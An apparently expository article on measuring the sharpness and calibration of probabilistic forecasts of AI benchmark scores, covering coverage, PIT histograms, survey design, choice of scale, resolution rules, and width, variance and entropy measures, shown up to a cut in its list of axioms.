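# Scoring the sharpness of probabilistic forecasts of AI progress

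## What sharpness is and how it differs from calibration

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible value of an unknown quantity, while a point forecast names a single value. In forecasts of AI progress, the quantity is often a future score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which developers compare their models. Most methods for judging probabilistic forecasts come from meteorology and economics. The judgement has two parts, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies with which outcomes occur. Sharpness is how tightly the forecaster concentrates the probability, regardless of the outcome.

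### One question and its distribution

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey from the end of 2024. In one question, respondents had to forecast the best score that any AI system would reach by 31 December 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects.

A complete forecast is a predictive distribution, which describes the probabilities a forecaster gives to all possible scores. Statisticians write it as a function F, where F(y) is the probability that the score is at or below y. Few people can draw such a curve by hand, so forecasters usually state a few quantiles instead. The 10% quantile is the value below which the forecaster puts 10% of the probability, and the 50% quantile is the median. A forecaster whose 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 70, 82 and 94 sees a 10% chance of a score below 70, a 50% chance of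 one below 82, and a 10% chance of one above 94. The range from 70 to 94 is the central 80% interval, which is 24 percentage points wide.

The best score was 80.9%, inside the interval. A single hit is very weak evidence of calibration, since a far wider interval would also have contained the result. Over many questions, a scorer can check coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the outcome. For 80% intervals, coverage should be about 80%. Lower coverage means the intervals are too narrow or are in the wrong place.

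Forecasts are also miscalibrated when their intervals contain the true value more often than stated, which is easy to overlook. If a forecaster labels intervals 80% and they contain nearly every true value, the label is wrong by almost 20 points, and a reader who trusts it will prepare for surprises that rarely happen. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) are therefore too generous when they write, in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, that a forecast with a huge, vague interval can be perfectly calibrated because the true value almost always falls inside.

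Calibration extends this idea from one interval to the whole distribution. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines calibration as the statistical consistency between forecasts and observations, so nobody can compute it until the outcomes are known. The paper defines sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so a scorer can measure it as soon as the forecaster submits them.

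### Narrow and Wide

To illustrate the difference, suppose two forecasters, Narrow and Wide, each give 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of 2025. Their forecasts are invented, but the results are real and come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the survey's outcomes.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Narrow (10/50/90%) | Wide (10/50/90%) | Result |
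|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 84 / 88 / 92 | 70 / 82 / 94 | 80.9 |
| Cybench | Finding and exploiting security holes in 40 tasks from hacking competitions | 55 / 62 / 69 | 45 / 65 / 88 | 82 |
| OSWorld | Carrying out everyday tasks in ordinary desktop and web programs | 55 / 60 / 65 | 40 / 60 / 80 | 72.6 |
| FrontierMath | Solving original mathematics problems that take experts hours or days | 36 / 40 / 44 | 20 / 40 / 65 | 40.7 |

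All figures are percentages of problems solved. Epoch AI first published 66.3 for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6. Both values are above Narrow's interval and inside Wide's.

Narrow's 80% intervals average 10 points in width and Wide's average 38, so Narrow's forecasts are almost four times as sharp. Their medians are identical on OSWorld and FrontierMath, three points apart on Cybench and six points apart on SWE-bench Verified, so nearly all of their disagreement is about how certain to be.

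Narrow's 80% intervals contain one of the four results, FrontierMath, and Wide's contain all four. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals would contain one or none of the results only about 3% of the time, which casts doubt on Narrow's calibration. The real figure is probably higher, because one strong new model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. Assuming independence again, a calibrated forecaster's intervals would contain all four results 41% of the time, but absurdly wide intervals would contain them too, so four questions are far too few to show that Wide is calibrated.

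### Maximizing sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues give the standard rule for weighing the two properties, which is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Among well-calibrated forecasters, the rule favors the one with the most concentrated distributions. Both parts of the rule are necessary, and a small simulation in their paper shows what goes wrong when a scorer considers only calibration.

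Each round of the simulation draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. μ stands for everything that anyone could know in advance, such as the present state of the atmosphere in a weather forecast. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the distribution that the outcome is drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

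Over 10,000 rounds, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7%, so the two were about equally well calibrated. But the climatological intervals were about 41% wider (4.65 units against 3.29), and that forecaster gave the same forecast every round. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about rain. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but more refined predictions would let people fit their plans to the day. The counterpart in AI forecasting would be someone who looks up how far top scores have risen in a year across many past benchmarks and submits that one distribution for every new benchmark. Over enough questions the coverage could be excellent, but the forecasts wouldn't help a reader tell which benchmark would move fastest.

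A forecaster can also fail in the opposite way, by being confident and wrong. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) adds a forecaster like this to the same simulation. The sign-reversed forecaster knows μ but flips its sign, and issues a normal distribution with mean −μ and variance 1. These intervals are as narrow as the ideal forecaster's, but the mean squared error of the central forecast is 5, compared with 1 for the forecaster who uses μ properly and 2 for the one who ignores it. The sign-reversed forecaster's 90% interval contains the outcome only about 54% of the time.

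Pohle's example also shows that sharpness differs from information. The sign-reversed forecaster's numbers contain all the information about μ, and a reader who discovered the error could flip the sign back and recover the ideal forecast. Pohle calls this information "resolution", a term from meteorology for how much outcomes differ when forecasts differ. In 1963 the meteorologist Sanders used "sharpness" to mean the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the forecast is known, which depends on the outcomes. Since 2007 most statisticians have reserved the word for the concentration of the forecast itself.

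Gneiting and colleagues' comparison of wind forecasts at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington shows why sharpness matters as well as calibration. Each of three methods made 5,136 forecasts of the wind speed two hours ahead. The first carried the latest reading forward, with a spread taken from recent errors. The second was a standard time-series model, and the third added readings from nearby weather towers and allowed for changing wind regimes. Their 90% intervals covered 89.2%, 90.4% and 88.4% of the outcomes, with average widths of 7.51, 6.55 and 5.31 metres per second. The third method's coverage was slightly the worst, two percentage points below the second's, but its intervals were about a fifth narrower than the second's. This was its most useful feature, which a check of coverage alone would not reveal.

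### The probability integral transform

Coverage tests one interval at a time. To test a whole distribution, statisticians use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability F(y) that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome y. A PIT value of 0.5 means that the outcome fell at the forecast's median, and a value of 0.95 means that it fell at the 95th percentile.

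If the forecasts match the processes that generate the outcomes, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of their forecast distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. A scorer therefore draws a histogram of the values and checks whether it is flat. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, show the usual departures with 100,000 simulated outcomes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A forecaster who assumes a standard deviation of 0.75 gets a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes fall in the tails of the forecast. One who assumes 2 gets a hump in the middle, and one who gets the spread right but misplaces the centre by half a unit gets a slope.

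The PIT values for Narrow and Wide loosely resemble two of these shapes, though four values each are too few for a meaningful histogram. The result fell below Narrow's 10% quantile on SWE-bench Verified, above its 90% quantile on Cybench and OSWorld, and near the middle on FrontierMath. Three of Narrow's four PIT values are therefore in the tails, as in a U-shaped histogram. Linear interpolation between Wide's quantiles gives PIT values of about 0.46, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.51, with none in either tail.

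Even with thousands of values, a flat histogram is weaker evidence than it looks. Gneiting and colleagues add two more forecasters to their simulation, both of whom issue wrong distributions. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes the correct distribution equally with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, from an earlier example by the meteorologist of that name, gives each forecast at random to one of three students. The first centres the forecast half a unit too high, the second half a unit too low, and the third centres it correctly but uses a variance of 1.69 instead of the correct 1.

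| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All four histograms came out essentially flat. Each of Hamill's students gives wrong forecasts, but too many outcomes fall in the tails for the two who misplace the centre and too few for the one who overstates the variance, and these errors cancel almost exactly in the pooled histogram. The forecasters do differ in interval width, with the ideal forecaster's intervals the narrowest and the climatological forecaster's the widest.

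### Stricter calibration, and whether it makes sharpness redundant

Auto-calibration is a stricter standard than the PIT check. It requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions follow that distribution. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) proves that auto-calibration implies a flat PIT histogram but that the converse fails, and notes that researchers increasingly regard checks pooled over all forecasts as insufficient. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's students fail the stricter standard, but the climatological forecaster passes, because the one distribution they always issue does describe the outcomes across all those occasions. A measure of concentration will penalize this forecaster for knowing nothing, but no notion of calibration based only on forecasts and outcomes will.

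Whether the 2007 rule is sound also depends on the standard of calibration. The 2007 paper conjectured, in terms it called deliberately loose, that the sharpest of the calibrated forecasters is the ideal one. This is false if calibration means only a flat PIT histogram, and the same paper contains a counterexample. Take two questions whose outcomes have true standard deviations of 1 and 0.25. The paper's construction gives forecasts with standard deviations of about 0.79 and 0.40, too narrow for the hard question and too wide for the easy one. The pooled PIT values are perfectly even, yet the average variance of the forecasts is 0.39, below the true 0.53. This forecaster is calibrated by the PIT and sharper than the ideal. Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, offers a proof that no such forecaster can exist, but the example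 meets the proof's conditions and contradicts its conclusion. The proof wrongly treats the PIT value as independent of the question it came from. Pooling predictable and unpredictable benchmarks into one histogram can therefore hide forecasts that are too wide for some and too narrow for others.

*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) showed that the conjecture holds if calibration means auto-calibration. The argument uses proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. Under any such rule, an auto-calibrated forecaster's expected score equals the score they would expect from their own distributions, which is a measure of sharpness. The ideal forecaster has the best expected score of all forecasters with the same information, and so is also the sharpest of those who are auto-calibrated.

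Economists have nevertheless objected to sharpness as a separate criterion. Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, argue that the 2007 simulation is unrealistic for time series, where each value depends on earlier ones. They show that existing statistical methods can distinguish good forecasts from bad ones in a more realistic example, and conclude that the extra criterion is unnecessary. Their tests check that the PIT histogram is flat and that successive PIT values are independent, as they should be in a well-forecast series.

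Tsyplakov doubts that such tests are always enough, and gives an example of a series in which each value is computed from the previous one by a rule that thoroughly scrambles it. A forecaster who issued the same normal distribution every time would pass ordinary PIT tests, although someone who knew the rule could forecast far better. With AI benchmarks, a more basic problem is that the tests need a long run of forecasts of one quantity, which a forecaster who answers four yearly questions about four different benchmarks doesn't provide.

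Tsyplakov concedes to Mitchell and Wallis that a separate criterion is somewhat excessive, since a proper scoring rule already balances sharpness against calibration and perfect auto-calibration may be out of reach. This is a real limit on the 2007 rule, which ranks forecasters who have passed a calibration test but provides no way to trade sharpness against calibration for those who have not. Narrow has probably failed, and Wide may have achieved the four hits with intervals wider than necessary, but the rule alone cannot determine how many points of width should offset a miss.

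A single score doesn't show why a forecaster did badly. A forecaster whose intervals are too narrow should widen them, while one who only predicts the historical average needs more information. Forecasters in other fields therefore report the components of the score as well as the total. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) evaluates its forecasts with proper scores and then checks calibration separately, because a forecast can score well by becoming sharper even as its calibration gets worse.

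## Preparing the forecasts: questions, scales and quantiles

Several choices made before scoring can each make the same belief look sharper or vaguer. Survey organisers decide which quantiles to ask for and which result counts as the outcome. The scorer then picks a scale, removes unusable answers and often has to turn three numbers into a whole distribution.

### Which quantiles to ask for

Narrow and Wide each gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The AI Digest's 2025 survey had nearly the same format, with respondents giving a median and optionally an 80% interval, according to Epoch AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey whose experts usually give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Risk analysts who interview experts often ask for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Metaculus, a forecasting website, accepts whole curves, and its technical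 documentation suggests building them from five quantiles.

| Quantiles | Probability outside the outer pair | Misses expected in 20 questions | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 50 / 75 | 50% | 10 | LEAP |
| 10 / 50 / 90 | 20% | 4 | AI Digest 2025 |
| 5 / 50 / 95 | 10% | 2 | Expert interviews in risk analysis |
| 5 / 25 / 50 / 75 / 95 | 10% | 2 (and 10 outside the middle pair) | Metaculus |

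Quartiles contain almost no information about the tails. If a forecaster's quartiles are 55 and 65 and their belief follows a normal curve, the 5% and 95% quantiles are about 48 and 72. If it follows a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, they are about 43 and 77. The two beliefs look identical in LEAP's format, although the Laplace curve's 90% interval is a third wider.

Asking for quantiles further out reveals more of the tail but makes the answers harder to check. Over 20 independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would have no misses about 12% of the time with 90% intervals, but only 1% of the time with 80% intervals, so it takes fewer questions for a perfect record to suggest that 80% intervals are too wide. Five quantiles (5/25/50/75/95) provide evidence about both the tails and calibration, but require two more numbers per question than three quantiles do.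 The ratio of the outer interval's width to the inner one's is a rough measure of tail weight (2.4 for a normal curve, 3.3 for a Laplace). For a yearly survey with a dozen or so questions, 10/50/90 is a sensible minimum.

Organisers can also fix the values and ask for probabilities, but this changes the answers, so forecasts from the two formats shouldn't be ranked together. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked for the number of years that would give a 50% chance had a median answer of 20. For those asked for the probability at a stated number of years, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that timelines in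 a 2019 survey were 57% shorter when the organisers fixed the probabilities.

### Which scale to use

Most benchmark scores run from 0 to 100%, so an interval near the top has little room to be wide. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 90%. The record can't fall, so a forecaster who knows nothing else might spread the probability evenly from 90 to 100, which gives an 80% interval from 91 to 99. That interval is 8 points wide, the same width as Narrow's interval on FrontierMath, even though the forecaster used only the record and the ceiling.

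One remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at a score of 50% and grow without limit as the score nears 100%.

| Interval | Width in points | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 90 to 98 | 8 | 1.69 |
| 91 to 99 (record and ceiling only) | 8 | 2.28 |
| Narrow on FrontierMath, 36 to 44 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Narrow on SWE-bench Verified, 84 to 92 | 8 | 0.78 |

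The interval from 90% to 98% is narrower in percentage points than the one from 45% to 55%, but more than four times as wide in log-odds. This is because going from 90% to 98% cuts the share of failed problems by a factor of five, from 10% to 2%, whereas going from 45% to 55% cuts it only from 55% to 45%.

A quantile of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so the scorer must cap it, and the choice of cap affects the width. The real ceiling may also be below 100%, because benchmarks contain faulty problems. Epoch AI estimates that the error rate on SWE-bench Verified is probably 5 to 10%. With a ceiling of 95%, the formula becomes ln(p / (0.95 − p)), and Narrow's interval there widens from 0.78 to 1.39. Points are easier to read and work well when all the forecasts are in the middle of the range. Log-odds are better for comparing a benchmark near saturation with one that is not. If the two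 scales rank the forecasters differently, a scorer should publish both.

Revenue has no ceiling and tends to grow by multiples, so the width of a revenue interval is better measured on a log scale. An interval from $10 billion to $20 billion and one from $30 billion to $60 billion each span a factor of two, but in dollars the second is three times as wide. A log scale also suits very small percentages. The 2025 survey included a question on the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, and the answer was about 0.6%. An interval from 0.5% to 3% would be only 2.5 percentage points wide, though it covers a sixfold range.

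Time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, also grow by multiples. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the width of a forecast interval is measured in doublings. An interval from 2 to 8 hours is two doublings wide, which corresponds to eight months of uncertainty about timing if horizons double every four months.

The AI Digest's 2026 survey includes a question about the doubling time itself, which traders can also bet on in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* (METR measures the horizons). The scale matters even more here. Intervals of 2 to 4 months and 6 to 8 months are equally wide in months. Expressed as doublings per year, they run from 3 to 6 and from 1.5 to 2, so the first is six times as wide as the second. On a logarithmic scale, each interval has the same width whether the question is about the doubling time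 or the rate.

Scorers can make these conversions after collecting the forecasts, because the logarithm of the 90% quantile of revenue is the 90% quantile of log revenue. Coverage and PIT values stay the same, but the widths and the scores that depend on them change, so scorers should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Dates and the chance of "never"

A forecast of a milestone's date has no natural upper end, because the milestone may never happen. LEAP's organisers handle this by asking two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round held in April and May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happens. The experts' median probability was 80%, and their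 median quartiles for the year were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

If those figures are treated as one person's forecast, multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation then puts the year with an even chance at about 2057, rather than 2050. The chance doesn't reach 90% in any year before 2100, so the 80% interval has no upper end and its width can't be calculated. A scorer can still measure the spread of the conditional years, as long as the probability of "never" is reported beside it. A scorer can also score the probability of the milestone by each of several fixed dates, and can do so for the early dates without waiting for the milestone.

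Metaculus lets question-writers leave the end of a range open, which groups all later dates together. According to its *Numerical question updates*, every date beyond the end of a question on supersonic transport earned the same points and could count as "never". Respondents in the online exercise *Forecasting thread existential risk* likewise entered "never" as probability beyond 1 January 2120, but they also stated it separately in a note so that readers could tell it apart from a late date.

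### From quantiles to a distribution

Interval widths and coverage need only the stated quantiles, but several measures of information and accuracy need a whole distribution. The simplest is a piecewise uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. For Narrow's Cybench forecast (55, 62 and 69), it puts 40% between 55 and 62, 40% between 62 and 69, and 10% in each tail. The scorer must decide where the tails end, which can be at 0 and 100 on a percentage scale. For an unbounded quantity, analysts often follow Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgement, and extend the range of the stated values by a fixed share.

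The alternative is a smooth curve, and the choice makes an enormous difference in the tails. The Cybench result was 82, far above Narrow's 90% quantile. All the distributions below match Narrow's stated quantiles exactly, except the last, where the added layer shifts them slightly.

| Distribution | Chance of a result above 82 | Density at 82, per point |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise uniform, 0 to 100 | 5.8% | 0.32% |
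| Logistic curve | 0.19% | 0.059% |
| Normal curve | 0.013% | 0.009% |
| Normal curve with 1% spread evenly over 0 to 100 | 0.19% | 0.019% |

Narrow's three numbers are consistent with a 1-in-17 or a 1-in-8,000 chance of a result above 82, depending on which tail the scorer chooses. Any score that uses the density at the outcome will therefore mostly reflect that choice.

A fitted curve may also miss the quantiles the forecaster gave. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution to quantities with limits at both ends and a gamma distribution to those with a limit at one end. Each distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't match three quantiles. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, where the curve is extrapolated.

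In one case Adamczewski reports from the 2023 survey, a respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the gamma curve fitted by earlier analysts gave it 99.98%. Those analysts had minimized the squared error of the probabilities, which treats a gap of 0.05 as equally serious at 50% and at 99%. The method produced very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through every stated point, but this barely changed the group's combined forecast. Poor fits therefore matter much more when scoring individuals than when combining their forecasts. The gamma also can't represent a chance that the milestone never happens, because its probability always approaches 100%. Zhang and colleagues think this partly explains why their combined curves were so steep.

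The problem remains when forecasters submit a whole curve, because the input tool determines much of the curve's shape. If they adjust only the centre and width, the shape of the tails comes from the tool rather than from their own judgement. On Metaculus, forecasters drag a slider to shape a bell curve, and can combine up to four such curves with different weights. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group, starts its users with a logistic curve but also lets them draw freely and type in the probability beyond each end of the range.

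Metaculus also limits how sharp a forecast can be. It stores each curve as 201 cumulative probabilities, which divide the range into 200 steps, and no step may contain more than 20% of the probability. An 80% interval must therefore cover at least four steps, or 2% of the range. That is 2 points on a benchmark from 0 to 100, and $4 billion on a revenue question with a range from 0 to $200 billion. Each step must also contain at least 0.005%, which adds up to the 1% layer in the last row of the table. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the layer prevents extreme scores. It also gives the curves that a scorer downloads slightly thicker tails than the forecasters intended.

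### Screening the answers

Some answers are inconsistent. Murphy and colleagues drop a forecast if its quantiles cross, for example if the 25% quantile is above the median, and Zhang and colleagues excluded 12 responses for a similar fault. Sorting the numbers is reasonable when the forecaster has plainly entered them backwards (92, 88, 84), but with 84, 70 and 92 it would be guesswork. LEAP's rule allows equal quantiles, so 40, 40 and 40 would pass and count as perfectly sharp. Requiring a minimum width, such as one problem on the benchmark, prevents this.

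Impossible values are harder to repair. Murphy and colleagues move any value outside the possible range to the nearest limit, which can make a mistaken forecast look sharper. An interval from 70 to 120% becomes one from 70 to 100%, and its width falls from 50 points to 30. The problem can be worse on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning tasks in the 2025 survey, where the highest possible average score is about 1.82. Epoch AI found some forecasts above that and suspects that the respondents hadn't considered the limit. Moving a forecast of 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 to the limit would turn it into a single point, so a scorer should drop any forecast whose median is impossible. In LEAP, the choice between moving and dropping forecasts made little difference overall, since the organisers adjusted or removed less than 1% of them.

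Murphy and colleagues also exclude people who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words of explanation per answer. They require both conditions because some experts finish quickly after skipping questions on which they have inside information. The rule removed two experts and 35 members of the public.

Missing intervals are much more common. Of the 378 people who forecast SWE-bench Verified in the 2025 survey, only 146 gave a valid interval. Those who did may differ from the rest, so their coverage can't be taken as the whole group's. Filling in a standard width for the others would only measure the scorer's assumption. In the 2026 survey every question was optional, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A respondent who answers only the predictable questions will have narrower intervals on average, so a fair comparison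 of two people uses only the questions that both answered.

The last check is the date of each answer. While the 2025 survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the organisers raised the stated record from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. In its review of the results, the AI Futures Project ranks the 138 people who answered before the announcement separately from the 275 who answered after it. LEAP had the same problem in its spring 2026 round, which opened with a record of 1.5 hours for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

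A new record also rules out values below it. Murphy and colleagues raise any FrontierMath forecast below the existing record to that record. If Wide had answered after the o3 announcement, applying this rule to both benchmarks would raise Wide's lower quantile from 70 to 71.7 on SWE-bench Verified and from 20 to 24 on FrontierMath. Wide would then be sharper on both without having made any new judgement. Both forecasters in the running example answered before the announcement, so their quantiles are unchanged.

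An out-of-date baseline harms accuracy more than sharpness. The 2025 survey gave the combined revenue of three AI companies as $4.7 billion, which included an August figure for OpenAI. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Starting from the survey's figure, someone who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast $9.4 to $14.1 billion instead of $12.8 to $19.2 billion. The two intervals are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, but the first is too low.

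### Which result counts

"The best score on a benchmark" can refer to several numbers unless the question specifies the models, the test conditions and the version. The 24% baseline for o3 on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests, but the organisers took the final result, 40.7%, from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%. If the final result had come from a developer and been higher by the same margin, about 5 percentage points, it would have been about 46%, and Narrow's only hit of the four would have been a miss.

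Benchmarks also change before forecasts resolve. A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 replaced or altered most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked about the original seven RE-Bench tasks, but the score used to resolve the question covered only five of them, and some of the newest models had not been evaluated on RE-Bench. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, LEAP's median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. However, the problems change, and scores on later sets may be lower.

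LEAP's rule for FrontierMath is a good model. It names Epoch AI as the source and excludes a harder tier of problems that Epoch AI was then adding. If the original problems change, the organisers will commission tests on the April 2025 version, and if no credible report exists, they will consult at least three outside experts. They can adjust or disqualify a score if a model has trained on the problems. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend similar fallbacks and strongly discourage changes once forecasting has opened. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies a question from the 2026 AI Digest survey about an index that combines many benchmarks. Unlike LEAP's rule, it will use whatever version of the index is official at the end of the year. The person resolving it may adjust the scores if their meaning changes, or declare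 the question ambiguous.

Some questions cannot be scored under any rule. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025, which left one question in that year's survey without an answer. LEAP's organisers excluded a question about AI in schools from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

A loose resolution rule also distorts sharpness directly. A careful forecaster widens the interval to allow for an unexpected version or test method, while a forecaster who never read the rule keeps it narrow and looks better informed about AI. When the rule permits two results, the scorer can compute every score under both and publish the ranking only if it stays the same.

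## Measuring the spread of a single forecast

After choosing the quantiles and the scale, a scorer can measure each forecast's spread. The usual measures are interval width, standard deviation and entropy. A newer one is based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The four mostly give similar results for forecasts with a single peak, but they can give completely different results for a forecast with two peaks, such as one from someone who thinks AI progress will either stall or jump.

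### Interval width

The width of an 80% interval is the 90% quantile minus the 10% quantile. On Cybench, Narrow's is 69 − 55 = 14 points and Wide's is 88 − 45 = 43. For several questions on the same scale, the scorer averages the widths. This is still common practice in other fields. For example, *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026), a paper on forecasting electricity prices, defines sharpness as the average interval width. The measure needs only two quantiles, keeps the units of the question and doesn't depend on how the scorer fills in the tails.

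Which of two forecasts is sharper can depend on the level of the interval. In Gneiting and colleagues' wind study, the method that carried the latest reading forward had narrower 50% intervals than the standard time-series model (2.63 metres per second against 2.74) but wider 90% intervals. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, avoid choosing one level by calculating the width at every level. Even the full set of widths doesn't identify the forecast, since a distribution and its mirror image have the same widths at every level.

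A more serious fault is that better information can make intervals wider on average. Suppose a benchmark score will land between 38 and 42 unless a new training method works, in which case it will land between 88 and 92. The method has a 16% chance of working in half of all years and no chance in the other half. A forecaster who can't tell the years apart always gives the jump an 8% chance. The 80% interval leaves out the top 10% of the distribution, which includes the jump, so it runs from 38.4 to 41.9 and is 3.5 points wide. A forecaster who can tell the years apart gives an interval 3.2 points wide when the method can't work and 51 points wide when it might, because the 90% quantile is then 89.5. Both forecasters are auto-calibrated, but the better-informed one's intervals average 27 points, nearly eight times as wide as the other's.

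Alexander Jordan proved that interval width has this fault in *On Sharpness Diagrams*, a paper for the workshop *Towards Trustworthy Predictions* (2026). Tsyplakov showed that the ideal forecaster is the sharpest of the auto-calibrated forecasters, but that result doesn't rule out the fault, because it measures sharpness by the expected value of a proper score, and interval width isn't such a value. The other three measures don't have the fault, because extra information can't make their averages worse.

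### Standard deviation

The standard deviation σ is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, weighted by probability:

σ = √( ∫ (y − m)² f(y) dy )

Here f is the forecast's density, m is its mean, and σ² is its variance. If Narrow's Cybench forecast follows a normal curve, σ is the 14-point width divided by 2.56, or 5.5 points.

With the same three quantiles and a piecewise uniform distribution from 0 to 100, Narrow's σ is 14.6 points. The difference comes entirely from the tails, because squaring gives distant values more weight. The outer fifth of the probability, whose distribution the scorer had to assume, contributes 93% of the variance. Under the same assumption, Wide's σ is 20.2 points, only 1.4 times Narrow's, although its interval is three times as wide. With three-quantile forecasts, σ depends mostly on the scorer's choice of tail. It is much more useful when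 forecasters submit whole curves.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how thinly a forecast spreads its probability, wherever the probability lies:

h = −∫ f(y) ln f(y) dy

A forecast spread evenly over w points has an entropy h of ln w, so any entropy can be converted to an equivalent width, e^h, which is easier to interpret. Narrow's Cybench forecast has an entropy of 3.12 with a normal curve and 3.49 with the flat tails, equivalent to even spreads over 23 and 33 points. Wide's has an entropy of 4.28 with flat tails, equivalent to 72 points. The choice of tail still matters, but much less than it does for σ.

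Machete (2011), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, argues that entropy is the right measure of sharpness and that variance and interval width are poor substitutes. The argument relies on Claude Shannon's result that a forecast with variance σ² has an entropy of at most ½ ln(2πeσ²), a limit that only a normal distribution reaches. A small variance therefore limits how high entropy can be, but a forecast with a large variance can still have low entropy. Machete also claims that a smaller variance guarantees a lower entropy, which doesn't follow, because reducing the variance lowers only the maximum possible entropy.

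The main inconvenience is that the entropy of a continuous quantity changes with its units. Writing scores as fractions instead of percentages subtracts ln 100, about 4.6, from every forecast's entropy, so Narrow's 3.12 becomes −1.49. Switching a time-horizon question from hours to minutes adds 4.1. The difference in entropy between two forecasts of the same quantity stays the same when the units change, though not when the quantity is moved to a logarithmic scale. A single entropy figure isn't meaningful on its own. Relative entropy, which compares a forecast with a reference distribution, doesn't depend on the units.

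Entropy can also mislead when a forecast contains a thin spike. If a forecaster spreads 80% of the probability evenly from 0 to 100 and puts the other 20% in a band 0.01 points wide, the equivalent width is 26 points. Narrowing the band to a millionth of a point reduces the equivalent width to 4 points, although the forecaster's claim has barely changed. Grouping the scores into steps at least as large as the value of one benchmark problem and using the discrete formula, H = −Σ p ln p, fixes this. With steps of 0.2 points, the value of one problem on SWE-bench Verified, the equivalent width is about 47 points however thin the spike.

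### Syrjänen's Gini-type measure

Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (since revised), proposes a measure S that runs from 0 to 1. It starts from four axioms for a question with finitely many outcomes:

- Normalization: S is 0 only when all outcomes are equally likely, and 1 only when a single outcome has all the probability.
- Symmetry: S depends on the list of probabilities and ignores which outcome has which.
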